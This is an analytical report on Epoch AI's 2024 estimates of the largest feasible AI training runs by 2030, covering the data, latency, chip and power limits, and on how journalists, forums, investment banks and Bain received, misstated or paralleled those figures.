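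All three memory makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. TechSoda writes that TrendForce expects the gap between packaging supply and demand to shrink from about 20 percent in early 2026 to 10 percent by the end of the year. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, TSMC announced that it would spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and its customers are still asking for more.

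The 2024 report identified the right bottlenecks. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four big AI chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. AI chips can therefore still take wafers from phones and computers, as Epoch AI expected. Wafer supply may matter more from now on, because Nvidia's new Rubin chips use TSMC's 3-nanometer process, where AI will take a larger share of capacity.

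### Why 30 times the data allows 900 times the compute

To calculate the data limit, Epoch AI first estimated that the indexed web, the pages search engines can find, contains 500 trillion tokens of text after removing duplicates. The largest known training dataset has 15 trillion. Epoch AI then used two rules to convert tokens into compute. The first is the Chinchilla rule, named after a 2022 DeepMind model, that a developer gets the most from a given amount of compute by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. The second is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token.

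500 trillion tokens ÷ 20 = 25 trillion parameters

6 × 25 trillion × 500 trillion ≈ 8e28 FLOP

If a developer starts from a model that follows the Chinchilla rule and gets 30 times the data, it should also use 30 times the parameters, which takes 900 times the compute (30 × 30). Multiplying the 3.8e25 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B by 900 gives 3.4e28 FLOP. This is lower than the result for a model that follows the rule, because Meta used nearly twice as many tokens per parameter as the rule recommends.

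Under the same rules, the headline run of 2e29 FLOP needs about 800 trillion tokens. Epoch AI expected the stock of web text to grow by 7 percent a year, to 750 trillion tokens by 2030. That would allow a run of 1.7e29 FLOP, so text alone would almost be enough. This assumes that developers can make effective use of the whole web. In the median case, they discard four fifths of the text as low quality and train on the rest five times, so the two adjustments cancel out. The limit is lower if a model learns less from the fifth pass over a page than from the first.

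A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token, which saves compute. Epoch AI noted that such models might run out of data at a tenth of the compute of dense models, or even less, but left them out because researchers understood their scaling poorly. It did not expect copyright to reduce the total supply of data much, but thought developers could lose access to some of the best material, such as books and newspapers.

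### Images, video and a very wide interval

Epoch AI estimated that the internet held about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. The video estimate comes mostly from YouTube, which had around 14 billion videos averaging ten minutes each. To add these to text, Epoch converted them to text tokens, with a central guess of 22 tokens per image or second of video. It based this guess on an efficient encoder that turns a small image into 32 tokens. The encoder's vocabulary is smaller than a language model's, so each of its tokens is equivalent to about 0.7 text tokens.

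20 trillion images and seconds × 22 tokens = 440 trillion tokens

Epoch AI's central estimates for images and video are 220 trillion tokens each, less than half the amount of text. Together with text, they come to 940 trillion tokens, slightly less than twice the text alone, which allows about 3.5 times as much compute. These estimates do not support Epoch AI's statement that images and video "might each contribute as much as text," which would triple the data and allow runs ten times larger. Even 940 trillion tokens would allow about 6e29 FLOP after the expected growth to 2030, three times the headline run. Audio adds only 50 to 100 trillion tokens.

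The value of an image is very uncertain. Epoch AI's range was 2 to 290 tokens, which it called "an extremely rough guess." Other inputs vary widely too: the text could be as little as 100 trillion tokens if developers use only existing collections, or 3 quadrillion if they can get private data. To show how the top of the final range could come about, Epoch AI combined several favorable values:

- 2 quadrillion tokens of text, plus 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each, make 6 quadrillion.
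- The stock doubles by 2030, to 12 quadrillion.
- Developers discard 80 percent for poor quality, leaving 2.4 quadrillion.
- They train on the rest ten times, for the equivalent of about 20 quadrillion.

The low end is about 400 trillion tokens, a fiftieth of the high end. Compute grows with the square of the data, so a 50-fold difference in tokens becomes a roughly 2,500-fold difference in FLOP. This is the main reason the interval for training runs is so wide, from 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP. The interval also doesn't account for the possibility, which Epoch AI acknowledged, that pictures might do little for a model's reasoning. In that case, a developer could have quadrillions of tokens and still lack the data it needs.

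### Synthetic data

Models can also write their own training data. Epoch AI thought this would probably help, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, a developer can have a model write many solutions to a programming problem, run each against a test and keep those that pass. Epoch AI excluded such data from its estimate to keep the data limit conservative.

Epoch AI calculated what this would cost if a developer used an existing model to write the data for a successor with ten times as much training compute. Earlier research suggested that a model that reasons step by step, at ten times the usual cost per answer, writes as well as a model trained with ten times the compute. For an existing model with N parameters:

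Writing one token: 10 × 2N = 20N FLOP

Training the successor on it: 6 × 3.2N ≈ 19N FLOP

The successor has 3.2 times as many parameters, since 3.2 × 3.2 is about 10. Generating the data would therefore take about as much compute as training on it, so a developer without enough human data would need twice the compute, a large but manageable increase. Epoch AI left synthetic data out because no one had shown that the method worked for the main training of a leading model. Models trained heavily on machine-written text can also get worse, which researchers call model collapse. If the checks on the data are unreliable, more effort eventually stops improving it.

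A year later, in *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI was more confident and expected synthetic data and images to make up for a shortage of human text. It reported that training datasets had been growing by a factor of 2.7 a year. At that pace, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens would grow to 500 trillion, the size of the indexed web, in about three and a half years, so developers could run short of new text well before 2030.

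### The latency wall

A language model consists of layers, and each layer uses the output of the one before it. During training, each batch of data has to pass through all the layers and back before the next batch can begin. These delays add up, and the limit they place on training is called the latency wall.

Epoch AI calculated the delay starting from its smallest part, the multiplication of two matrices. Starting each multiplication on a chip takes about 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second), and combining the results of several chips in one server takes another 9.2. Each layer needs four multiplications in a row, and the data passes through it twice.

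One multiplication: 4.5 + 9.2 = 13.7 microseconds

One layer: 4 × 2 × 13.7 ≈ 110 microseconds

Epoch AI rounded this to 120 and asked how large a model could be trained in nine months. Larger models need more layers (roughly in proportion to the cube root of their parameters) and more data. The answer was 700 trillion parameters. Such a model would have about 900 layers and train on 14 quadrillion tokens, in batches of 60 million:

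One batch: 900 × 120 microseconds ≈ 0.11 seconds

Number of batches: 14 quadrillion ÷ 60 million ≈ 230 million

Total: 230 million × 0.11 seconds ≈ 25 million seconds, a little over nine months

This run would take 6e31 FLOP. But a cluster large enough for it would have to split each multiplication across many servers, and signals are slower between servers than within one. In Epoch AI's example of 300 million H100s, each exchange involves 16 servers of eight chips and takes about 50 microseconds, which raises the delay per layer to 400 microseconds. The largest possible run then drops to 7e30 FLOP.

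Larger batches would reduce the number of training steps. Each step uses a batch to estimate how to adjust the model's parameters, and a larger batch gives a more accurate estimate. Beyond the critical batch size, extra data improves the estimate very little. Epoch AI took its batch size of 60 million tokens from speculation about GPT-4. It thought the critical size probably grows with the model, perhaps as the cube root of the number of parameters, and used this assumption for its published interval of 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP. It wrote that such growth would raise the latency limit by an order of magnitude, yet its interval for a fixed batch size was nearly the same, at 2e30 to 2e32 FLOP.

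Developers can delay reaching the latency limit by connecting servers more directly, improving the software that exchanges results, or building models with fewer layers. They can also put more chips in each server group. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes current Nvidia racks that link 72 chips, compared with the eight in the 2024 calculation. The largest known training run, Grok 4, is still about 6,000 times smaller than the low end of the estimated range for the latency limit.

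Epoch AI later stopped discussing the latency limit. Its follow-up, *AI in 2030*, has chapters on data, hardware and energy but none on latency. Epoch AI's research since then has concentrated on chips, with databases of sales, components and imports.

### Training by trial and error

The data and latency estimates concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text or images. Since late 2024, developers have added a lot of reinforcement learning. They give the model problems, let it write out long attempts, check the answers and adjust the model toward what worked. The resulting models, called reasoning models, also use more compute after training because they write thousands of tokens before they answer.

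Reinforcement learning weakens the data limit more than the others. The model produces its own training text, so the size of the web no longer determines how much compute a developer can use, and the rule of 20 tokens per parameter does not apply to this part of training. Epoch AI concluded that training compute could keep growing even if human data grew much more slowly. Developers need good problems with checkable answers, and the 2024 interval does not measure the supply of these. They are plentiful in mathematics and programming but scarcer elsewhere.

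Reinforcement learning has the opposite effect on the latency limit. A model writes its attempts one token at a time, and each token depends on the previous ones. When Epoch AI compared its calculations with real measurements, it found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per token. An attempt of 1,000 tokens therefore takes at least five seconds, almost 50 times as long as a whole batch in the pretraining example. The limit does not fall by a factor of 50, because developers can have the model work on many problems at once and generate new attempts while it is still learning from earlier ones. But the 2024 calculation leaves out this delay, so the limit may be lower for a run that consists mostly of reinforcement learning.

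When a model writes tokens, the chip spends most of its time fetching data from memory, and much of its arithmetic capacity sits idle. The assumed utilization of 40 percent may therefore be too high for reinforcement learning, and HBM becomes more important. New chips have improved especially at this memory-heavy work. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which read and write long texts as they carry out tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

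Developers use the same chips to train models and to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them only 3.4-fold, though it calls the demand figures highly uncertain. If serving customers reduced training's share of a developer's chips from 80 to 50 percent, the median chip limit would fall from 9e29 to about 6e29 FLOP. If the largest developer also had an eighth of the world's chips, about the share OpenAI has, instead of a third, the limit would be 2e29, the same as the power limit. The world had twice as many chips at the end of 2025 as the middle path predicted, and doubling the number of chips in this calculation would raise the limit to about 4e29.

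## The first readers in the press and on forums

Most of the people who wrote about the report in its first weeks were technology journalists, newsletter writers and members of online forums. They wanted to know whether AI could keep growing at the same pace, and nearly all understood Epoch AI's answer as yes. Some reported most of the conditions attached to that answer, while others reported hardly any. Several also changed the numbers, usually without noticing.

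### From "feasible" to "yes"

The newsletter ExoBrain (2024) covered the report three days after publication, under the heading "Super-size my training run". Its summary describes increases of many thousand-fold as possible, "but now without constraints", where "now" is almost certainly a typo for "not".

Singularity Hub, a technology news site, also published an early article, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted on 1 September as *AI Models Scaled Up 10,000x Are Possible by 2030, Report Says* (2024). The writer began with reasons for doubt: AI already used a lot of electricity and tens of thousands of advanced chips, the industry had been through chip shortages, and good training data might run out. The writer then asked whether such growth was technically possible, "assuming companies continue to invest in AI scaling", which kept Epoch AI's distinction between what developers could do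 and what they would pay for. The article concluded that continued growth was technically possible but not certain. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis also reposted it, but he co-founded Singularity University, the organization behind the site, so his repost is little evidence of how outsiders received the report. The technology blog Next Big Future was more optimistic and treated the four limits as engineering problems to solve.

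The Decoder put the factor of 10,000 in its headline and, directly below, named power and chip production as the biggest obstacles. It also said that data was the most uncertain of the four limits, and that major advances would follow only if larger scale led to better performance.

Someone posted a link to the report on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety, and added the word "yes" to the title. The post had no text until a moderator pasted in the report's introduction so that people could decide whether to follow the link. The introduction gives the intervals for all four limits and states the condition that developers must be willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

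John Clark, who summarized the report for two mailing lists on 24 August, also gave the answer as "yes", after a spoiler alert.

| | Answer at the top | Main figures kept | Caveats kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | Growth by a factor of 10,000 "could" happen | 2e29 FLOP; 1 to 5 GW on one site, 2 to 45 GW over several; 100 million H100-equivalents | Power and chips as obstacles; uncertainty about data; "major challenges" |
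| LessWrong link post | "Yes" | The headline figure and the intervals for all four limits | All those in the report's introduction |
| Clark | "Yes" | 1e29 FLOP; 6 GW; 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | Uncertainty about chips; latency as a later problem |

All three treated the report as news about the future of AI. None of them used it to argue for building or buying anything, or for slowing down.

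### What changed in the retelling

Clark wrote that training runs of 1e29 FLOP "will be happening" by 2030, while Epoch AI had called runs of 2e29 likely feasible. He described the 1e29 runs as 10,000 times larger than GPT-4, but they would be 5,000 times larger. He also wrote that such a run would take 6 GW for a year, whereas Epoch AI's calculation assumed about seven months.

Clark's largest change to the report's findings made the future look more constrained. Epoch AI estimated that a single developer could devote 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents to one training run, after its rivals and customers had taken their share. Clark presented this as the number that all manufacturers together would make in 2030. Readers of The Decoder could easily have made the same mistake, because it wrote only that there would be enough capacity to produce 100 million for AI training. The Decoder also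 wrote that training at one location would "require" 1 to 5 GW, which the report gives as the limit on how much power a campus could get.

Clark conceded that 6 GW "may seem like a lot" and compared it with the roughly 1,200 GW that all American power plants could generate. Epoch AI's report makes the same comparison but adds others that are less reassuring. Six gigawatts is 0.5 percent of American generating capacity, but 1.3 percent of the country's average power output in 2023 and about 30 percent of what all American data centers consumed.

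Comparing the expected need of 6 GW with total capacity is the least useful, since most of the 1,200 GW already serves other customers and a developer cannot draw on all of it from one place. It is more useful to compare it with the 8 GW that a single developer could probably obtain, which is only a third more. None of the three accounts included the 8 GW. Of these figures, Clark gave only the 6 GW, and The Decoder and the LessWrong post gave only the range of 2 to 45 GW, so readers of all three could not see how close the expected need was to the expected supply.

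### Comments and a podcast

The LessWrong post on the report had only two comments by November 2024. One reader asked whether anyone had written counterarguments, and another doubted that AI would need so much scaling or electricity. Epoch AI had left open whether developers would want to scale that far, and limits on supply matter only if they do. Developers have since had their own reasons to hold back from much larger training runs, which gives the second reader's objection some support.

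About a year later, another reader returned to review the post and judged that the report had held up. This reader, who had cited the report in a research paper, pointed out that its finding about limited power came before the 2025 boom in energy stocks. That is close to a business-case reading, since an electricity shortage benefits owners of power plants. But the boom is weak evidence that the finding was right, because share prices can rise when investors expect a shortage, whether or not one ever limits a training run.

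Tamay Besiroglu, one of the report's authors, discussed it at length in *Tamay Besiroglu on AI in 2030*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast. The institute campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Besiroglu said it was quite likely that training compute could keep growing fourfold each year through the decade. After briefly discussing why scaling matters, he and the host turned to how capable AI would be in 2030 and what work it might automate. They then spent 14 minutes on whether the investment would pay off, a question the report had largely set aside. The limits to expanding compute, the report's main subject, came last, after 79 minutes.

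### A similar machine, eight months later

In April 2025, Konstantin Pilz of Georgetown University and three co-authors from Epoch AI published *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which drew on data from about 500 systems built since 2019. The largest at the time was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and about $7 billion worth of hardware, and needed 300 MW of power. They found that the number of chips in the leading systems had been growing by a factor of 1.6 a year and the cost of their hardware by 1.9, while their power needs had doubled every 13 months. If these trends continued, the leading system of June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW.

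The dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but it included about half of the systems behind the largest training runs. The projection simply extends past growth and does not estimate how much power a developer could get.

Each of the 2 million chips would be about ten times as fast as an H100, so the system would have the speed of 20 million H100s. At the 2024 report's rate of 8e14 FLOP per second for each H100, it could complete the headline training run in under five months:

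20 million × 8e14 = 1.6e22 FLOP per second

2e29 ÷ 1.6e22 ≈ 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

The two papers therefore describe roughly the same amount of hardware.

| | August 2024 report | April 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How large a training run could one developer carry out in 2030? | How large will the leading system be if trends continue? |
| Location | One campus or several | One campus |
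| Computing capacity | About 16 million H100-equivalents for a six-month run | About 20 million H100-equivalents |
| Hardware cost | About $100 billion for a six-month run, $200 billion for three months | About $200 billion |
| Power | 6 GW | 9 GW |
| Main comparison for the power | The 8 GW that a developer could probably obtain | Nine nuclear reactors, more than any existing industrial site uses |
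| Conclusion | Likely feasible, with power as the first limit | Chips and money likely available, with power as the main constraint |

The two papers hardly disagree on the facts, and much of their difference in tone comes from whether a system must stand on one campus. Pilz and his co-authors counted only systems on one continuous site, so they had to ask whether a single site could get 9 GW. By the 2024 report's estimates it probably could not, since Epoch AI expected campuses of 1 to 5 GW and thought more than 10 GW unlikely. The 2024 report reached its encouraging answer by letting the developer use several sites. The 2025 paper also suggests this option, and notes that Google and OpenAI had reportedly already trained models across several systems. It cites the 2024 report for the likely growth of chip production and for the 6 GW figure, which it calls slightly lower than its own.

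The choice of comparison explains the rest of the difference in how the two papers sounded. The 2024 report would have sounded alarming if it had described its 6 GW as the output of six reactors, and the 2025 paper would have sounded almost reassuring if it had described its 9 GW as less than 1 percent of American generating capacity.

PYMNTS, a news site about payments and commerce, covered the 2025 paper under the headline "AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030". The headline fairly summarizes the paper's conclusion, and the article also mentions training across several locations. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* drew on the same findings but led with cost. It added that some investors thought companies were spending too much on AI, and that the head of Britain's National Grid had suggested the network might need an overhaul. ITPro's headline figure understates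 the price of a data center because it covers only the hardware. Pilz and his co-authors put the building at about $10 billion per gigawatt, or another $90 billion.

Editors' choices mattered as well as the researchers', and a handful of articles is too few to separate their effects. Neither PYMNTS nor ITPro mentioned the August 2024 report, so their articles show how the press received other work by Epoch AI. The same is true of Huq (2025), whose S&P Global article on Epoch AI's joint study with EPRI led with a possible tenfold rise in AI's power demand. Epoch AI ranked power as the first limit on scaling in both 2024 and 2025, though the contrast between the two years' headlines might suggest that it had changed its mind.

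So far, the largest sites have grown faster than the 2025 paper projected. On its trend, the leading system would need 600 MW in June 2026 and 1 GW a year later, but Amazon's New Carlisle site can already draw about 1.2 GW. The paper found that computing capacity in the leading systems doubled every nine months, while Epoch AI has since measured a doubling time of seven months. Microsoft's plans for its Fairwater campus in 2028 are also slightly above the trend. The projection becomes harder to match after that, rising to 5 GW in 2029 and 9 GW in 2030.

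## Investment banks and consultancies

Investment banks had more reason than journalists to study Epoch AI's estimates, because their clients buy shares in chip makers, data-center owners and power companies. Yet their public research does not appear to cite or use the August 2024 report. Sell-side analysts, who write research for the clients of banks and brokers, based their forecasts on chip sales, utility contracts and Nvidia's expected revenue, so they did not need to estimate the largest possible training run.

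### The search for citations

Web searches for the report's title, and for "Epoch AI" together with Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs or Barclays, found no bank document that cites the report. The searches did not name JPMorgan, Citi, UBS or Bank of America, so the finding is weaker for those four. Banks also reserve much of their research for clients, so a bank could have used the report without the public knowing. Many Morgan Stanley forecasts, for example, become public only through news articles, which usually leave out the footnotes and chart credits where a reference to Epoch AI would appear.

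Banks that name their sources do not list Epoch AI among them. The references in Barclays' *AI revolution* (2025) include the International Energy Agency (IEA), McKinsey and the Uptime Institute. In *Bridging a $1.5tr Data Center Financing Gap*, Patkar, Tyler and colleagues (2025) credit Morgan Stanley's own estimates for their power forecasts. In Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions*, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) rely on the bank's projections for Nvidia. Citi (2024) credits a property firm, data providers and company reports for its forecast of data-center demand.

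The only credit to Epoch AI is in *How Can We Meet AI’s Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025), by the consultancy Bain. It opens with a chart of computing demand whose source line reads only "Epoch AI". The data may come from the 2024 report, but it is at least as likely to come from one of Epoch AI's databases, so the chart doesn't count as a direct citation.

Morgan Stanley, Barclays and Goldman Sachs all made their forecasts before Epoch AI's report came out, which is better evidence than a lack of citations that they reached their conclusions about AI's strain on the power supply, and who could profit from it, without the report. Morgan Stanley's *Powering GenAI*, published in January 2024, seven months before the report, forecast that generative AI would use 224 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2027, about as much as Spain, and highlighted 14 stocks that could benefit. Barclays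 made its forecast in June 2024, and Epoch AI used Goldman Sachs's forecast as an input to its own calculation.

### Morgan Stanley's shortfall

Morgan Stanley's model starts by estimating how many of each of more than 35 types of AI chip will be sold, how much power each type needs and what share will run in the United States. Patkar and colleagues put that share at about 55 percent. They expected American data centers to add 11 GW in 2025 and more each year after that, for a total of 65 GW by the end of 2028, including about 51 GW for generative AI.

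The bank then compares demand with the power that developers can get through the usual channels. By November 2025 its demand figure had risen to 69 GW. The Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 sets out the rest of the sum:

69 GW of demand − 10 GW in data centers under construction − 15 GW from existing grid access = 44 GW

Morgan Stanley thought developers could cover much of the 44 GW power shortfall through what it calls "time-to-power solutions", which avoid the wait for an ordinary grid connection. Investing.com's *Morgan Stanley sees up to 20% shortage of US power* (2025) gives the bank's estimates: 15 to 20 GW from gas turbines, 5 to 8 GW from Bloom Energy's fuel cells and 5 to 15 GW from data centers supplied by nuclear plants. The bank expected a shortage of about 13 GW to remain. But even without the Bitcoin mines that owners are converting into data centers, these three sources add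 up to 25 to 43 GW, which would leave a shortage of 1 to 19 GW.

Morgan Stanley has revised its figures every few months. The bank itself published its February 2026 figures in *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck* (2026). Most of the others come from press reports: 鉅亨網 for December 2024, *Morgan Stanley names key winners amid growing AI power gap* (2025) for December 2025, Lichtenberg's *Morgan Stanley warns an AI breakthrough Is coming in 2026* (2026) for March 2026, and Fortune (2026) for August. The June figures come from Waggs's *Can the grid deliver the watts the chips have already ordered?* (2026), an unofficial newsletter that draws on a workbook for the bank's clients.

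| Date of forecast | US demand by 2028 | Shortfall before quick fixes | Shortfall after quick fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | – | 36 GW | – |
| November 2025 | 69 GW | 44 GW | about 13 GW |
| December 2025 | – | 47 GW | – |
| February 2026 | 74 GW | 49 GW | – |
| March 2026 | – | – | 9 to 18 GW |
| June 2026 | 67.6 GW | 37.7 GW | about 11 GW |
| August 2026 | – | 38 GW | – |

The bank's November and February figures both implied 25 GW of available power, so the shortfall grew only because the bank raised its forecast of chip sales, mainly Nvidia's.

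The drop from 49 to 38 GW may reflect a change in the years covered rather than an easing. The December 2025 figure covered 2025 to 2028, while the August 2026 figure covers 2026 to 2028. Removing 2025 would take out about 11 GW of demand, which equals the drop. The July 2025 model showed 54 GW of new demand for 2026 to 2028. If the June 2026 workbook covers the same three years, the bank's forecast for them has risen by a quarter.

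Epoch AI and Morgan Stanley nearly agree on the supply of power for American data centers. Epoch AI assumed 40 GW of capacity in 2024 and growth of 15 percent a year, which adds 30 GW by 2028, compared with Morgan Stanley's 25 GW. Epoch AI calculated the largest training run that this supply would allow, so it did not report a shortfall. Morgan Stanley instead started with a given number of chips and calculated how far the power supply would fall short of what they needed.

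Morgan Stanley's method therefore doesn't require an estimate of how large training runs can get. Epoch AI's headline training run would draw 6 GW in 2030, or 8 percent of the 74 GW that Morgan Stanley expected new American data centers to need in 2028. A chip needs power whether it trains a model or serves customers. If latency or a lack of data stopped training runs from growing, the forecast would change only if developers also ordered fewer chips. Goldman Sachs's model puts AI investment at $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031. Lee and Greenbaum likewise find that the balance between training and serving customers has little effect on the size of that investment, though it affects how soon the investment pays off.

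Morgan Stanley needs some reason to believe that developers will keep buying chips. According to Lichtenberg, its March 2026 report cited Elon Musk's belief that ten times the compute doubles a model's "intelligence", and added that the scaling laws behind this were holding. Epoch AI's report contained little about what larger training runs would achieve, beyond a comparison with GPT-2 and GPT-4. Musk's claim is also hard to test, because intelligence has no agreed unit.

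The weakest part of the shortfall estimate is its assumption that the chips' location is fixed. Patkar and colleagues acknowledge that developers who cannot find power in the United States would probably install their chips abroad. By their figures, lowering the American share from 55 to 45 percent would move about 9 GW of demand abroad, which is most of the shortage the bank expected to remain after the quick fixes.

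### Why early power is worth a premium

Morgan Stanley's case for buying power companies rests on the cost of waiting. Longport's *Missed out on US stock AI?*, an investor site's summary of the bank's research from May 2024, notes that the wait for a grid connection had grown from under two years in 2008 to five in 2022. It gives the example of a developer who gets power two years before its rivals, with chips that stay useful for six years. A rival that has already bought its chips loses a third of their useful life. With the H100 prices in Epoch AI's report, the loss comes to:

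$30,000 × 2/6 = $10,000 per chip

$10,000 ÷ 1,700 W ≈ $6 per watt

A gas plant without carbon capture cost about $0.90 per watt. The developer could thus pay several times the normal price for a power supply and still come out ahead, if it came two years sooner. (A developer that can postpone its chip orders loses less on hardware, though it also earns nothing in the meantime.)

The bank's recent figures are higher. Waggs reports that in the June 2026 workbook, power that arrives three years early is worth $13.33 per watt. Lichtenberg describes a "15-15-15" pattern in data-center deals: 15-year leases, 15 percent yields and $15 of net value per watt. At $15 per watt, the owner of a 1 GW site gains $15 billion.

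Epoch AI had made a similar cost comparison and found it reassuring, because developers could afford to build more power plants. Morgan Stanley concluded that anyone who can deliver power soon can charge a great deal for it.

Morgan Stanley also presents the quick fixes in its forecast as investment ideas. Besides turbines, fuel cells and nuclear sites, it favors Bitcoin-mining companies, which control almost 20 GW of large sites with firm grid agreements. According to *Morgan Stanley names key winners amid growing AI power gap*, the bank considers converting these sites into data centers the fastest route to new power and the least risky for AI companies. It thinks miners can profit either by buying AI chips and renting out the finished data center, as IREN has done in a five-year deal with Microsoft, or by leasing only the building and power long term to a tenant that brings its own chips.

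In February 2026, Morgan Stanley warned that data-center operators could run short of power over the next two years. It saw the shortage as an opportunity for suppliers of gas, nuclear power, fuel cells and storage, which would be able to raise their prices. The bank estimated that the gap between the price of electricity and the cost of generating it could widen by 15 percent, and that the whole power supply chain could gain $350 billion.

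Morgan Stanley cautioned that power companies selling electricity at market prices might suffer if politicians acted to lower household bills, and that equipment costs had risen 30 percent since 2019. A lasting shortage could also hurt suppliers by reducing demand. Lee and Greenbaum expect delays in power and equipment mostly to postpone construction. But they write that if enough projects stall at once, investors may begin to doubt that AI will earn its money back in time, and developers may then cut their plans. A fuel-cell maker would then lose orders even though the grid was still as congested as before.

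Citi argues that electrification and concerns about energy security should support heavy investment in power even if demand from AI moderates. For investors in power equipment who accept this, the size of the largest training run in 2030 matters very little.

Banks have their own interest in these arguments. Morgan Stanley discloses on the front of its reports that it does business with companies it covers. Dubach (2026), in *Every Bulge Bracket Bank Agrees on AI*, read 12 reports from large banks, including JPMorgan, UBS, Citi and Bank of America, and found none that advised clients to reduce their exposure to AI. He notes that Goldman Sachs earns fees on the data-center and energy deals it describes and that Barclays lends to energy projects. Dubach is one commentator with a small sample, but the disclosed interests are reason enough not to treat the banks as independent sources. Their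 clients seem less certain about AI. Dubach cites an October 2025 Bank of America survey in which 54 percent of fund managers thought AI shares were in a bubble.

### Barclays and the utilities' contracts

Barclays analysts added up the future supply that utilities had contracted to provide, rather than counting chips, and concluded that the electricity use of American data centers could grow by 14 to 21 percent a year through 2030. Barclays calculates that use would rise from between 150 and 175 TWh in 2023 to as much as 560 TWh in 2030, or 13 percent of current American demand. The 560 TWh figure is near the top of the range, and growth at the midpoint would give about 500 TWh.

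A contract is firmer evidence than an application for a grid connection, but it doesn't guarantee that the customer will use all the power. Barclays lists further uncertainties, including more efficient chips, slow adoption of AI, shortages of grid equipment and local opposition to data centers.

Barclays describes its forecast as well above the consensus. It compares its midpoint of 18 percent with five other forecasts, which range from 7 percent (the IEA) to 14 percent (the research firm DC Byte). The gap looks wider because of the comparisons Barclays chose. It uses a 10 percent scenario from EPRI, while Epoch AI had used EPRI's 15 percent scenario for a rapid expansion of AI, and it leaves out Goldman Sachs's figure of 15 percent.

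If Epoch AI had used Barclays' growth rates for its own power limit, the result would have been more encouraging. At 18 percent a year:

Total capacity in 2030: 40 GW × 1.18⁶ ≈ 108 GW

Left for AI: 108 − 60 = 48 GW

Largest training run: 48 GW × 33% × 80% ≈ 13 GW

The full range of 14 to 21 percent gives about 7 to 17 GW, compared with Epoch AI's 8 GW. A higher forecast alarmed Barclays because it meant more demand on the grid, but Epoch AI treats the same forecast as supply, so a higher number allows a larger training run.

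Barclays discusses training runs on a single page. It says that computing requirements for major language models grow about sevenfold a year and that models could exceed a billion exaflops by 2026 and hundreds of billions by 2028. It defines an exaflop as a billion billion calculations per second, which is a speed, not an amount of computation. If the figures are meant as totals, they correspond to 1e27 FLOP and at least 2e29 FLOP, which would put Epoch AI's headline training run two years earlier than Epoch AI did. They are also inconsistent with the stated growth rate, since two years of sevenfold growth from 1e27 FLOP would reach only 5e28 FLOP.

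Barclays adds that training one model could take "several, if not tens of, gigawatts". This resembles Epoch AI's range of 2 to 45 GW, but Barclays does not cite Epoch AI. Barclays's forecast of 14 to 21 percent does not depend on this figure, because the contracts would imply the same growth even if no training run ever exceeded 1 GW.

Barclays presented its findings as a public problem. Its press release, Barclays (2025), emphasized the strain on resources and the difficulty of meeting emissions targets, and called on governments, technology companies and the energy industry to work together. The report recommends no shares, but it gives examples of shortages that created difficulties for AI companies and brought business to others. While Musk's xAI waited for grid capacity in Memphis, it reportedly ran mobile gas generators, and the utility Entergy was developing three gas plants for a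 Meta campus in Louisiana. A later Barclays publication on the global energy race is closer to a business case. It estimates that the world could need about $3.6 trillion of energy investment a year and describes this as potentially one of the coming decade's largest investment opportunities.

### Bain and the risk of unused capacity

Bain, a strategy consultancy, wrote its 2025 report for executives who must decide how much to build. The report begins with the claim that AI's demand for computation has grown at more than twice the rate of Moore's law, the old rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Epoch AI's data on training compute would support a stronger claim, because fourfold annual growth means a doubling every six months, four times as often as Moore's law. Bain may have used a different data series, and it notes that the line for chip efficiency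 in its chart is only illustrative.

Bain then gives its own estimates, which it does not credit to Epoch AI. It expects AI computing to require up to 200 GW worldwide by 2030, including 100 GW in the United States. Bain calls the American figure "new demand" in its summary and "total demand" in the text. The difference is large, because the country already had about 40 GW of data centers in 2024. A total of 100 GW would be close to the 90 GW that Epoch AI assumed, while 100 GW of new demand would mean about twice as much growth as Epoch AI assumed.

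Bain estimates that building the data centers would cost about $500 billion a year. Cloud companies can sustain roughly one dollar of investment for every four dollars of revenue, so they would need $2 trillion in annual revenue to pay for it. Bain calculates that they would still be $800 billion short even if businesses moved all their in-house computing budgets to the cloud and reinvested their AI savings from sales, marketing, customer support and research.

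A limit on training runs matters more to Bain than to either bank, because Bain's clients have to bet on whether compute will keep growing. Bain warns that if they build for continued growth and the trend slows, they could be left with "catastrophic unutilized power and compute capacity". Clients that hold back lose customers to competitors that built more if the trend continues. Epoch AI's report would have helped with only part of this decision, because it contained little about revenue, where Bain finds the gap.

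Bain also says power may be the hardest shortage to fix, because new plants and power lines can take four years or longer to build. Executives could take this as a reason to secure electricity early, though those commitments would be wasted if demand fell short, and power companies could lose money too. In separate advice, Bain tells utilities to find out which data-center customers are serious before investing, since utilities cannot afford large projects that end up mostly unused.

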